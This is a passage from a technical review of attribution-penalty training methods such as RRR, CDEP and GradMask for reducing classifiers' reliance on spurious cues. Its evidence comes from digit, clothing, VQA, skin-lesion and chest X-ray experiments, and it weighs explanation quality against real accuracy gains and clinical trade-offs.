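| Worst-case search + gradient penalty | 69.8% | 69.5% | 67.5% |

The gradient penalty alone did as well as the combined method when the background changed a little, but hardly better than no penalty when it changed a lot. This is what one would expect if the penalty made the model insensitive only to small changes in the background. Noise is close to what the combined method trains on, though, so that method might have a smaller advantage on a new kind of natural background.

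The second set is a six-class sample of Salient-ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs with masks for core and spurious regions. It had about 600 images, and the network was pretrained. Adding noise to the irrelevant regions gives a measure that is closer to reliance than accuracy alone:

| Training method | Accuracy | With noise in irrelevant regions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 96.4% | 87.5% | 8.9 |
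| Gradient penalty | 88.3% | 82.2% | 6.1 |
| Worst-case search | 93.8% | 90.2% | 3.6 |
| Worst-case search + gradient penalty | 94.6% | 93.8% | 0.8 |

The gradient penalty made the network a little less sensitive to the irrelevant regions but lowered accuracy by eight points, which fits the idea that it flattens the core features too. The test set was a quarter of the images, only about 150, so a difference of two or three points amounts to a few photographs. The better results also take longer to compute. On the skin images, the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, and combining it with worst-case search took 7 times as long.

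The most extreme change to a cue is to remove it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared removal with attribution penalties on small pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. The cue was a coloured square, the type of background or a tint over the whole image. One method also trained the network on copies that showed only the garment on a plain background. It raised accuracy on images with random cues by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while methods that constrain input gradients raised it by at most 1.6. The gradient methods improved the explanations much more, increasing the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average.

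Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance by showing the networks the cue without the garment and the garment without the cue. Training on garment-only copies most reliably improved accuracy on the garment relative to the cue, especially for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. The gradient-based methods had smaller and less regular effects. λ went no higher than 1, so a stronger penalty might have helped, but small values already changed the explanations and larger ones added little. Cutting out the garment helped less with the tint, because the garment keeps its tint when the background is removed.

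## Testing the penalty with other explanation methods and with wrong masks

Dembinsky and colleagues found in their experiments that penalties on input gradients improved a network's explanations far more than its behaviour. Two checks help to tell whether the network changed or only its explanations did. One is to explain the trained network with a method that the penalty did not use. The other is to repeat the training with a mask that marks the wrong pixels and see whether accuracy still rises. Friedrich and colleagues did both when they compared six training methods on Decoy MNIST and on a version with small images of clothing.

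### Six methods and the wrong-reason score

Four of the six methods penalize attribution to the grey square. RRR does this with input gradients, CDEP with contextual decomposition, and RRR-G with Grad-CAM. RBR, from Shao and colleagues, multiplies input gradients by influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would change the trained network. HINT instead rewards Grad-CAM attribution to the digit or garment. The sixth method, counterexamples, has no explanation term and adds copies of the training images with random pixels in place of the square.

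To compare the resulting explanations, Friedrich and colleagues introduced the wrong-reason score:

$$\text{WR} = \frac{\sum_d M_d\, b_d}{\sum_d M_d}$$

The mask $M_d$ is 1 for pixels in the square. For each image, negative attributions are set to zero and the rest are scaled to between 0 and 1. Then $b_d$ is 1 if the pixel's attribution exceeds a threshold, such as the average over all test maps, and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of the square's pixels that exceed the threshold, not the share of the map's total attribution that lies on the square.

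These are averages over five runs with a small convolutional network. The wrong-reason scores are for the digits. "IG" in the paper's tables means input gradients, although elsewhere it often stands for integrated gradients.

| Training method | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, clothing | WR, input gradients | WR, Grad-CAM | WR, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No squares in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% | – | – | – |
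| Unpenalized | 78.9% | 58.3% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 78.6% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

On both data sets, RRR brings accuracy back to the level reached by training without squares. Training with counterexamples does nearly as well and was faster on the digits, taking 178 seconds compared with 492 for RRR. But it needed considerably more annotated images than RRR, for which a few dozen were enough.

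All these accuracies are somewhat optimistic for the methods with a λ, because Friedrich and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest test accuracy.

### Is the square still in use at 0.0%?

After training with RRR, the score on the digits is 0.0%, 13.3% or 32.1%, depending on the explanation method. The square has 16 pixels, so these scores correspond to 0, about 2 and about 5 pixels. The methods could disagree for at least three reasons: the network still uses the square, Grad-CAM and LIME wrongly highlight it, or the penalty has suppressed the input gradients more than it has changed the network's behaviour.

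As in the original experiment, accuracy this high with random shades is strong evidence that the network doesn't rely heavily on the square, but the shade could still change the probabilities slightly. LIME might detect this, because it works from the network's outputs on altered images.

The wrong-reason score doesn't measure the size of such an effect. Suppose a tenth of the pixels in a typical map have an attribution of 1 and the rest are near zero, so that the threshold is about 0.1. A square with an attribution of 0.11 gets the same score as one with an attribution of 1. The score can also miss reliance on a square because it ignores negative attributions. If a square is evidence for "7" but the network correctly answers "3", the square may have lowered the network's output for "3", and the wrong-reason score would count that negative attribution as zero.

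There is also good reason to doubt the explanation methods. Friedrich and colleagues show an image on which Grad-CAM does not highlight the square for the unpenalized network, even though that network's accuracy makes clear that it uses squares. Grad-CAM can also highlight a square that the network does not use, because its maps are coarse. If each pooling layer in this network halves the width of its input, as is usual, a cell in the last convolutional layer responds to an area of 14 by 14 pixels. In a corner, that area includes the square and may also include part of the digit, and enlarging the map to the size of the image spreads the attribution over both.

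LIME's scores seem to have a floor. None of the methods in the table brings them below 32%, including counterexamples, which never penalize an explanation. A network trained on digits without squares would be a good control, because it cannot have learned what the shades mean. If LIME also highlighted about a third of the square for that network, the 32.1% for RRR would not be evidence that RRR's network still relies on the square. The comparison includes no wrong-reason scores for such a network.

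The third possibility is overfitting to the penalized explanation method, which clearly happens to some extent. RRR gets the lowest score by input gradients and RRR-G the lowest by Grad-CAM, but RRR-G still scores 11.9% by input gradients. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the "internally-used explainer". Overfitting doesn't explain the whole drop, because RRR also cut the Grad-CAM score by about two thirds and the LIME score by nearly half. Most plausibly, RRR removed most of the reliance on the shade, but less than its score of zero by input gradients suggests. A flip rate for the shade would settle this more directly than another explanation method.

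The results for HINT show that the Grad-CAM score can be a poor guide to accuracy. On the digits, HINT raised both accuracy and the score, but on clothing it lowered the score from 34.8% to 27.8% without improving accuracy. On skin images, several methods also lowered the scores without raising accuracy.

### Penalizing several explanation methods at once

*One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) added integrated gradients as a fourth measure. (XIL is explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct a model's explanations.) The integrated gradients score on the digits was 41.3% without a penalty and 0.0% with RRR. This is some evidence against a staircase response to the shade, because integrated gradients should register such a response if the baseline is a black image. But the digit brightens together with the square between that baseline and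 the actual image, so the score does not isolate the effect of the shade.

The follow-up also gives HINT's score by input gradients as 21.9% instead of 11.9%, with the same standard deviation, so one number is probably a misprint. If 21.9% is right, HINT hardly changed that score.

The main experiment penalized several explanations together:

| Training method | Accuracy, digits | WR, input gradients | WR, Grad-CAM | WR, integrated gradients | WR, LIME |
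|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 32.1% |
| RRR + RRR-G | 98.1% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 29.6% |
| RRR + RRR-G + RBR | 98.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 27.9% |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that combining methods improves the explanations further. But a low Grad-CAM score is not an independent check once the loss includes Grad-CAM, and adding that penalty did not raise accuracy. On the clothing data set, adding it to RRR lowered the Grad-CAM score from 24.2% to 2.7%, while accuracy fell from 89.4% to 86.9%. LIME scores hardly changed on either data set, and none of these penalties used LIME.

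Researchers still often train and evaluate with the same explanation method. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) penalized Grad-CAM attribution outside the areas radiologists had marked on chest X-rays. For one network, the share of Grad-CAM attribution inside those areas rose from 14.0% to 62.5%, while mean average precision, a measure of classification performance, rose only from 0.635 to 0.669. They acknowledge that better Grad-CAM maps are not direct evidence of what causes the predictions. More generally, Dembinsky and colleagues point out that training can give a model clean attributions while it still uses the spurious feature.

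### A mask that misses the square

The second check keeps the penalty and its strength but removes the useful information from the mask. Friedrich and colleagues marked a 5-by-3-pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows. If accuracy rises as much as it does with the correct mask, the gain must come from some effect of the extra loss term that doesn't depend on the cue's location, such as a general restraint on the network's weights.

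Here are the gains over the unpenalized network, in percentage points, with the reported standard deviations:

| Method | Digits, wrong mask | Digits, correct mask | Clothing, wrong mask | Clothing, correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 3.3 ± 6.4 | 19.9 ± 1.2 | 1.4 ± 4.4 | 31.1 ± 2.9 |
| RRR-G | −4.2 ± 6.1 | 18.5 ± 1.8 | 7.9 ± 4.4 | 20.3 ± 4.2 |
| RBR | −22.1 ± 39.6 | 20.2 ± 1.2 | −37.3 ± 24.5 | 29.3 ± 3.3 |
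| CDEP | 17.8 ± 1.7 | 18.2 ± 1.8 | 12.2 ± 4.8 | 18.4 ± 2.6 |
| HINT | 4.1 ± 9.0 | 17.7 ± 1.5 | −3.2 ± 18.2 | −0.1 ± 4.8 |
| Counterexamples | 0.3 ± 3.0 | 20.0 ± 1.3 | −1.2 ± 3.9 | 29.4 ± 3.3 |

RRR scores 16.6 points higher with the correct mask than with the wrong one on digits, and 29.7 points higher on clothing. For CDEP, the difference is 0.4 points on digits, well within the noise, and 6.2 on clothing. Friedrich and colleagues therefore conclude that CDEP fails the sanity check, because if it hardly matters what the user marks, the reason for asking the user is "questionable".

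Even with the wrong mask, the CDEP network classifies about 96.7% of digits correctly when the square's shade is random, so it must have become much less dependent on the shade. But the control undermines the explanation for the gain. The same doubt applies to the 97.2% that Rieger and colleagues reported for CDEP on Decoy MNIST, since they had no wrong-mask control. A similar control for the film reviews could penalize a harmless word instead of "text" and "video".

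The wrong mask could not have overlapped the square, because the squares are four pixels wide and sit in the corners, while the mask is a rectangle in the middle of the row. It should also have missed most digits, which seldom reach the top or bottom edge. Garments often do, so the rectangle may have covered part of them, and the control is less clean on those images.

An indirect connection is harder to rule out. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so a penalty that weakens the response to a flat patch at the edge could also weaken the response to a flat grey square in the corner. This would help explain CDEP's gain, but RRR also acts on shared filters and gained only 3.3 points.

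The strength of the penalty may be part of the answer. Friedrich and colleagues used a λ of 1,000,000 for CDEP, the highest value they tried, and 10 for RRR, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the losses have different scales. A fairer control would tune λ separately for the wrong mask, because a value that suits the correct mask may be too weak or too strong for the wrong one. RBR may have been an extreme case, because its accuracy varied enormously between runs with the wrong mask, and Friedrich and colleagues suspect that training collapsed.

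They also tried an empty mask, with which CDEP gained 3.5 points on digits and 6.0 on clothing. They present these gains as a second warning sign, but with standard deviations of 4.5 and 8.7, the gains could easily be noise. The comparison with the rectangle is more informative because it suggests that CDEP's large gain on digits requires penalizing *some* pixels, even if they are the wrong ones.

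On digits, RRR gained 19.6 points with a mask covering only half of the square, nearly as much as with a full mask. Counterexamples gained only 6.7, because the other half of the square remained in the added images and still predicted the label. An incomplete mask can therefore hurt a penalty less than it hurts pixel replacement, at least when the marked and unmarked parts look alike. HINT's results are harder to interpret. On clothing, it gained 21 points when the mask showed half of the garment and nothing when it showed all of it. This difference is probably due more to unstable training than to the masks.

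### Random regions in visual question answering

Researchers had already found a similar problem in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture but can use the wording of the question as a cue. If "tennis" is the usual answer to questions about sports, a model can often be right without using the picture. HINT and a related method, SCR, try to correct this by making the answer more sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant, not by penalizing the cue itself.

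Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the choice of regions mattered. They used a data set called VQA-CPv2, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test data. They fine-tuned a standard model with the relevant regions, with the importance scores reversed so that irrelevant regions counted most, and with random scores. In one version, they drew new random scores for every pass through the data. The test accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

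| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new each time | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The model without either method scored 40.1%. The differences between the regions were not statistically significant, and at 0.2 points or less they were much smaller than the gains of 8 to 9 points. The HINT model trained on relevant regions also agreed with the other HINT models about 90% of the time on which questions it got right, compared with 84% for the original model.

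Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, a general restraint on training that keeps the model from fitting the usual answers so closely. HINT and SCR lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On another data set, where the usual answers stay the same at test time, they lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to about 59–61%. To test their explanation, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the regions with a loss term that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With this term applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy.

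So the models probably relied less on the wording of the question, much as CDEP with a wrong mask relied less on the square. The accuracy gain did not show that they had learned to use the right part of the picture. Training with relevant regions improved the attributions somewhat, but the most influential region was still outside the three most relevant ones for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's.

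### Replies to the random-region result

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, showed that with a different training method, it can matter whether the regions are correct. VisFIS penalizes attribution to irrelevant regions and rewards agreement with human annotations. It also trains the model on images with only the relevant regions left, and trains it to be uncertain when those regions are missing. On artificial images with a shifted test set, accuracy was 36.8% without guidance, 43.8% with VisFIS, and 33.3% with VisFIS using random regions. Random regions also did worse than no guidance on two sets of real photographs.

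This is good evidence that VisFIS uses the information in the annotations, but weaker evidence that attribution penalties themselves help. The penalty on irrelevant regions alone reached 38.9%, about the same as training on images with random regions removed (39.1%), which needs no annotations. HINT and SCR reached 38.0% and 37.3%. Although VisFIS was the most accurate method, its explanations agreed less with the human annotations than those of the model without guidance.

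Ying and colleagues found that an explanation's agreement with people predicted correct answers only when the explanation was also faithful, meaning that keeping or removing the highlighted regions affected the model's confidence as the explanation implied. For unfaithful explanations, agreement had almost no relation to accuracy.

A model can also sometimes answer correctly on shifted test data without using the relevant parts of the picture. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) checked whether models' answers on several such tests depended on the relevant objects. On one large test set, about two thirds of the correct answers from each of two models did not properly depend on them. Accuracy on that test can therefore improve without the model using the picture any better.

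The "relevant" regions may also have been poor guidance. Reich and Schultz (2024) found in a second paper, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, that only 30% of the training questions in their main data set came with all the visual information needed to answer them. The models receive a list of objects from a detector instead of the raw picture. The detector misses some objects and misidentifies others, so a region in the right place can still be identified as the wrong object.

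When the missing information was filled in during training, models trained without guidance reached 62.5% accuracy on shifted test questions with complete inputs, compared with 64.2% for HINT and 68.8% for VisFIS. With the original inputs, HINT had lowered accuracy on the same questions from 55.9% to 54.8%. These results don't include a comparison with models guided toward random regions, so they don't fully answer the objection of Shrestha and colleagues. On a second data set, where people had marked relevant areas by uncovering parts of a blurred picture, filling in the missing objects brought no consistent benefit.

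## Medical images: skin patches, hospitals and X-ray views

The skin images of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) contain a spurious correlation that nobody added on purpose. About half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn to classify a lesion as benign from the patch alone. These data are more realistic than digits with grey squares, but the results are harder to interpret because researchers know only some of the cues and can't easily add or remove them.

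### Leaving out the patched images

Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 ISIC images whose diagnosis was certain, 19,372 of them benign and 2,282 malignant. A program made the masks by dividing each image into regions of similar colour and marking those that differed strongly from typical Caucasian skin. The classifier was a VGG-16 network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, and the loss gave the two classes equal weight.

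The results use two measures, F1 and AUC. F1 combines the share of flagged lesions that are malignant with the share of malignant lesions that the network flags. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

| Training method | F1, no patches | AUC, no patches | F1, all test images | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
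| Patched images left out of training | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| RRR | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

CDEP scored best on every measure, but its F1 was only 0.02 higher than that of a model trained without the patched images. The scores are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.012. Leaving out the patched images discards about 45% of the data, but this probably hurts performance little because it keeps all the cancer images, the rarer class.

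The poor result for RRR is weak evidence against penalizing input gradients. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches, and training broke down at higher learning rates, so they could not search widely for good settings. By contrast, *Reveal to Revise* (2023) found that RRR gave the most consistent results of the correction methods it compared on ISIC images with band-aids and artificial cues. RRR reduced the attribution to the cue and raised performance on test images altered to contain it.

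As with the film reviews, a test without the cue shows little about how much the network relies on it. If a patch lowers the network's cancer score by a fixed amount, its absence shifts every score in this test equally and leaves the AUC unchanged.

Comparing the two test sets doesn't solve this problem. The unpenalized network's AUC is 0.06 higher when the test includes patched images, but this is weak evidence that it uses the patches, because the network that never saw a patched image in training gains 0.05. The patched lesions must be easier to classify for some other reason. Heo and colleagues suggest that these images are easier because they consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale.

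### Fewer false alarms, more missed cancers

F1 can also rise while a network misses more cancers, provided that it raises enough fewer false alarms. Heo and colleagues give accuracy separately for benign lesions without a patch, benign lesions with one, and cancers. The last column of this table is the average of the two groups without patches:

| Training method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancer | Average without patches |
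|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Worst-case search | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Interval bounds | 68.4% | 98.5% | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| Worst-case search + gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

With CDEP, accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rises by 16 points, but the share of cancers the network misses rises from 20.4% to 37.8%. These figures are averages over three runs. Accuracy on cancers had a standard deviation of 6.6 points without the penalty and 4.7 with CDEP, so the size of the drop in that accuracy is uncertain.

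A doctor might use such a classifier to decide whether to take a biopsy, so a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while a missed cancer can delay treatment. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 lesions without patches, 50 of them malignant. At the accuracies in the table, CDEP would reduce false alarms from about 419 to 265 but raise missed cancers from about 10 to 19. Overall accuracy would rise from 57% to 72% despite the additional missed cancers.

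Worst-group accuracy, which Heo and colleagues use as a main measure, also hides the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms, because it treats them as equally bad. It rises from 55.9% to 60.9% with CDEP because the worst group was benign lesions without a patch and is now usually cancers.

The last column suggests that CDEP mostly moved the point at which the network classifies a lesion as malignant, and did not make it better at telling cancers from benign lesions in images without patches. A doctor could probably have got a similar trade-off from the unpenalized network by requiring a higher score before flagging a lesion.

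Such a shift is what one would expect from removing this cue. When the two classes have equal weight in training and half of the benign lesions have patches, an image without a patch is malignant with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

before the network has looked at the lesion at all. A network that uses patches therefore learns to be suspicious of every unpatched image, which helps it catch cancers and also makes it raise false alarms. If it ignores patches, the starting probability falls to one half. Part of the 79.6% accuracy on cancers was thus a product of the cue, and a clinic could lower the threshold again to catch more cancers. But anyone who kept the usual threshold after applying the penalty would miss more of them.

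Worst-case search trains the network on altered patches. Combining it with the gradient penalty gave the best average in the last column, so the combination may have slightly improved how well the network judges lesions. The network was about as accurate on benign lesions as on cancers, which Heo and colleagues take as a sign that it depends less on the patch. But a shift in threshold could also bring the two accuracies closer together.

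### Painting over the patches

For some of their networks, Heo and colleagues measured reliance more directly. They replaced each patch with an average colour that looks like skin and classified the image again:

| Training method | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy with patch painted over |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case search | 99.0% | 62.2 ± 17.0% |
| Interval bounds | 98.5% | 81.6 ± 16.5% |
| Interval bounds + gradient penalty | 99.6% | 82.5 ± 9.5% |

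Painting over the patch changed at least 37% of answers from "benign" to "malignant" for the network trained with worst-case search, and at least 17% for the one trained with interval bounds. So all three networks still used the patch, even though their training was meant to make them ignore it. Some of the drop in accuracy could occur because the painted area looks unnatural, but the 62.2% accuracy after painting is close to the 65.4% that the network trained with worst-case search scored on benign lesions that never had a patch.

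Worst-case search and interval bounds had almost the same worst-group accuracy, 64.4% and 64.2%, even though one of the networks may rely on patches about twice as much as the other. The standard deviations over three runs are large, so the size of this difference in reliance is uncertain. Heo and colleagues don't give the corresponding figures for the unpenalized network, RRR or CDEP, so the test can't show how much an attribution penalty alone reduces reliance on patches.

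### Clean maps at the same accuracy

Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained VGG-16 on ISIC images and tested it on images without patches. The unpenalized network reached 88.4% accuracy. None of the six training methods improved on that, but the explanations changed a great deal. Penalizing Grad-CAM attribution (RRR-G) left accuracy at 88.4% and reduced the Grad-CAM wrong-reason score, the share of patch pixels that the map highlights, from 35.2% to 0.9%.

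The penalty acts on these same maps, but the score also fell from 63.6% to 34.7% with LIME and from 33.2% to 11.9% with input gradients, so training probably changed how the network responds to patches. CDEP's results are less consistent. It lowered the Grad-CAM score to 5.4% but raised the LIME score slightly, to 67.4%.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that training can improve explanations even where it doesn't improve accuracy. But their accuracy measure may have been unable to detect an improvement. With the proportions in Rieger and colleagues' data, a network that calls every lesion benign would score about 81% on images without patches. One of the six methods, RBR, scored 80.3%. Overall accuracy also can't show whether a method reduced false alarms but missed more cancers.

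Friedrich and colleagues also tested the same cancers together with patched benign lesions. The unpenalized network scored 93.0% on this set, 4.6 points more than on the set without patches. With RRR-G the gap was only slightly smaller, at 3.9 points, even though the patch had almost disappeared from the Grad-CAM maps. They take the remaining gap as a sign that the networks still use patches to some extent. However, the network trained without patched images shows that such a gap can have other causes.

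The three ISIC comparisons differ in almost everything except the patches:

| | Rieger and colleagues | Heo and colleagues | Friedrich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Pre-trained VGG-16, early layers frozen | Small convolutional network, not pre-trained | Pre-trained VGG-16 |
| Measure | F1 | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
| Test images | Without patches | With and without patches | Without patches |
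| Unpenalized | 0.56 | 55.9% | 88.4% |
| RRR | 0.46 | 60.2% | 88.1% |
| CDEP | 0.61 | 60.9% | 87.9% |

Heo and colleagues attribute CDEP's weaker result in their experiment to the different measure and the lack of pre-training. Class weights may also matter. Heo and colleagues' unpenalized network scored 41 points higher on benign lesions with patches than on those without, whereas Friedrich and colleagues' figures imply a gap of only about 6 points. If Friedrich and colleagues did not weight the classes, an image without a patch would have only about a 19% probability of being malignant, rather than two thirds. The lack of a patch alone would then seldom cause a benign lesion to be classified as malignant, so removing this cue could raise accuracy very little.

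### Rulers and dark corners

Masking the patches leaves every other cue in place. Rieger and colleagues noticed that doctors often photograph a lesion with a ruler when they think it is cancer. In what they call a very rough count, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones showed some sort of measure. With equal class weights, a ruler alone makes cancer likely:

$$\frac{0.13}{0.13 + 0.05} \approx 0.72$$

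The heat maps of both networks, with and without CDEP, highlighted the rulers. A network could therefore rate a patient's harmless mole as more dangerous because the image includes a ruler.

Rulers and patches shift the network's predictions in opposite directions. A test cannot reveal that the network relies on rulers if rulers and patches are absent from the test images or keep their usual link to the diagnosis, and the ISIC test images came from the same collection as the training images. Rulers are also rare enough that a network could misuse them consistently without much effect on its overall score.

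After Friedrich and colleagues trained with RRR, Grad-CAM maps highlighted another cue, the dark corners that some skin cameras leave in the image. They had no masks for these corners. They see the method's ability to reveal an unknown cue while correcting a known one as an advantage. The same maps may also mean that the network has replaced one shortcut with another, although a highlighted corner doesn't establish that the corner affects the diagnosis.

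Such features are common in the ISIC 2019 training set. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) counts 9,187 images with dark edges, 3,445 with ruler marks and 621 with ink marks, and provides masks for these features. These counts don't measure how closely each feature is correlated with the diagnosis, which determines how useful it is as a shortcut.

It is also hard to tell whether the network uses a cue or the explanation method merely highlights it. *CAMEO* (2026) found that a variant of Grad-CAM consistently marked a ruler in the upper right corner of skin images, and attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp edges. If that is right, the ruler could be bright on the map even if the classifier made little use of it. A more direct test is to remove the lesion and keep the rest of the image. According to *CAMEO*, Bissoto and colleagues did this with skin images and found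 that classifiers stayed accurate, which is hard to explain unless the surroundings contain some information about the diagnosis.

One response is to correct the cues in turn, as *Reveal to Revise* did for band-aids, rulers and skin markers. Someone must still notice each cue and obtain masks for it, and the rule used to make the masks may not work for other patients. Rieger and colleagues' rule marks regions whose colour differs from light skin, so on darker skin it could mark the skin itself. Friedrich and colleagues point out that their ISIC images show only Europeans with lighter skin.

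### Diseases tied to a hospital or a view

Some cues have no clear outline, such as slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, and note that networks trained to detect pneumonia have learned to recognize the hospital, because the disease was more common in some hospitals than in others. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether masks help against such cues in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

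In the hospital experiment, a network had to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the training data, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH. These shares were reversed in the validation and test data. Each collection and each diagnosis made up half of every set, so healthy patients came mostly from the NIH in the training data and mostly from PadChest in the validation and test data.

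The view experiment paired pneumonia with the direction of the X-ray beam, which passes through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Again, 90% of the patients with the disease had one view in training and the opposite view in validation and testing.

A network that uses only the hospital or only the view would have an AUC of 0.90 on the training data and 0.10 on the test data. When the cue and the disease were uncorrelated in both training and testing, the unpenalized network reached an AUC of 0.93 for enlarged hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia. These figures are rough reference points for the results.

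For the heart, the mask was a circle that kept the middle of the image and covered the edges, because the hospitals' images differed visibly around the shoulders. For pneumonia, Viviano and colleagues used boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of disease, and treated everything outside them as irrelevant.

### GradMask and ActDiff

The comparison included RRR and a related attribution penalty called GradMask. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the network's raw scores for healthy and diseased, and $M$ is 1 outside the relevant region, GradMask adds

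$$\lambda\left\lVert M \odot \frac{\partial\,|s_0 - s_1|}{\partial x}\right\rVert_2$$

to the loss. Unlike the RRR penalty, this one keeps its strength when the network is unsure.

ActDiff doesn't penalize attributions at all. It makes a copy $\tilde x$ of each image in which the pixels outside the relevant region are shuffled, and adds

$$\lambda\,\lVert h(\tilde x) - h(x)\rVert_2$$

where $h$ is the output of a late hidden layer. The network is thus supposed to represent the image in the same way whether or not the surroundings are intact. An adversarial variant trains a second network to tell the two representations apart and trains the classifier to prevent this. The simplest method just trains on the shuffled copies and tests on complete images.

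To score the maps, Viviano and colleagues took as many of the highest-rated pixels as the relevant region contains and divided the overlap of the two areas by their union. This gives 1 for a perfect match. If the region fills half of the image, a random map scores about one third, so the scores for the large circle and the small boxes are not comparable. The table shows averages over ten runs, with the overlap measured on maps of input gradients:

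| Training method | Hospital: AUC | Hospital: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Unpenalized, no correlation in the data | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

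In the hospital experiment, GradMask and ActDiff improved both the AUC and the maps. Training on shuffled copies gave the highest AUC, although it varied a lot between runs, and its maps were no better than before and highlighted the shoulders more. That is understandable, because this network was never trained on real shoulders, so it couldn't learn to connect them with a hospital, but it also wasn't trained to ignore them.

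None of the methods came close to an AUC of 0.93. GradMask recovered about a sixth of the AUC lost to the correlation, and training on shuffled copies recovered about 30%. Traces of the hospital probably appear all over the image, including inside the circle, where a penalty on the edges cannot remove them.

In the view experiment, map quality was an even poorer guide to how well a network generalized. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.08. GradMask had the best maps, with an overlap of 0.17, but an AUC of only 0.49. The unpenalized network trained without the correlation had the same overlap as GradMask and an AUC of 0.76.

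GradMask's lead in map quality depends partly on the explanation method. GradMask penalizes input gradients, and it is clearly ahead when the maps are made from input gradients. When Viviano and colleagues instead blanked out parts of the image and recorded the change in output, GradMask's overlap was 0.08, the same as the unpenalized network's.

An AUC of 0.49 is also ambiguous, because a network can score about 0.5 either by learning nothing or by using both the lungs and the view, if the errors from one cancel the successes from the other. The 0.56 for shuffled copies may be no better. The same method scored 0.50 when the data had no correlation between view and disease, which suggests that the network learned little from shuffled images that helped it on complete ones.

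RRR's results are again weak evidence of what a well-tuned gradient penalty can do. In both experiments, the search for λ selected 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, so the penalty was almost switched off. The highest value in the search was 10, whereas Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000 on digits, though the two scales may not match.

### Crosses, boxes and the authors' conclusion

Viviano and colleagues began with artificial images, on which maps and accuracy improved together. Each image contained one or two crosses, and the network was trained to predict how many. In the training images, a small box appeared in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right corner when there were two. The test images swapped these positions. The unpenalized network learned to use the boxes and had a test AUC of zero. The penalties moved the attribution from the boxes to the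 crosses, and better maps correlated with higher AUC across training runs. The only exception was the network trained on shuffled copies, which generalized even though its maps still highlighted the box.

A box in a corner can be masked without touching the crosses, so knowing where the network looks is almost enough to know what it uses. But the hospital and the X-ray view change the whole image. A network that looks only at the lungs can still recognize the view from them, and its attribution map will look sensible.

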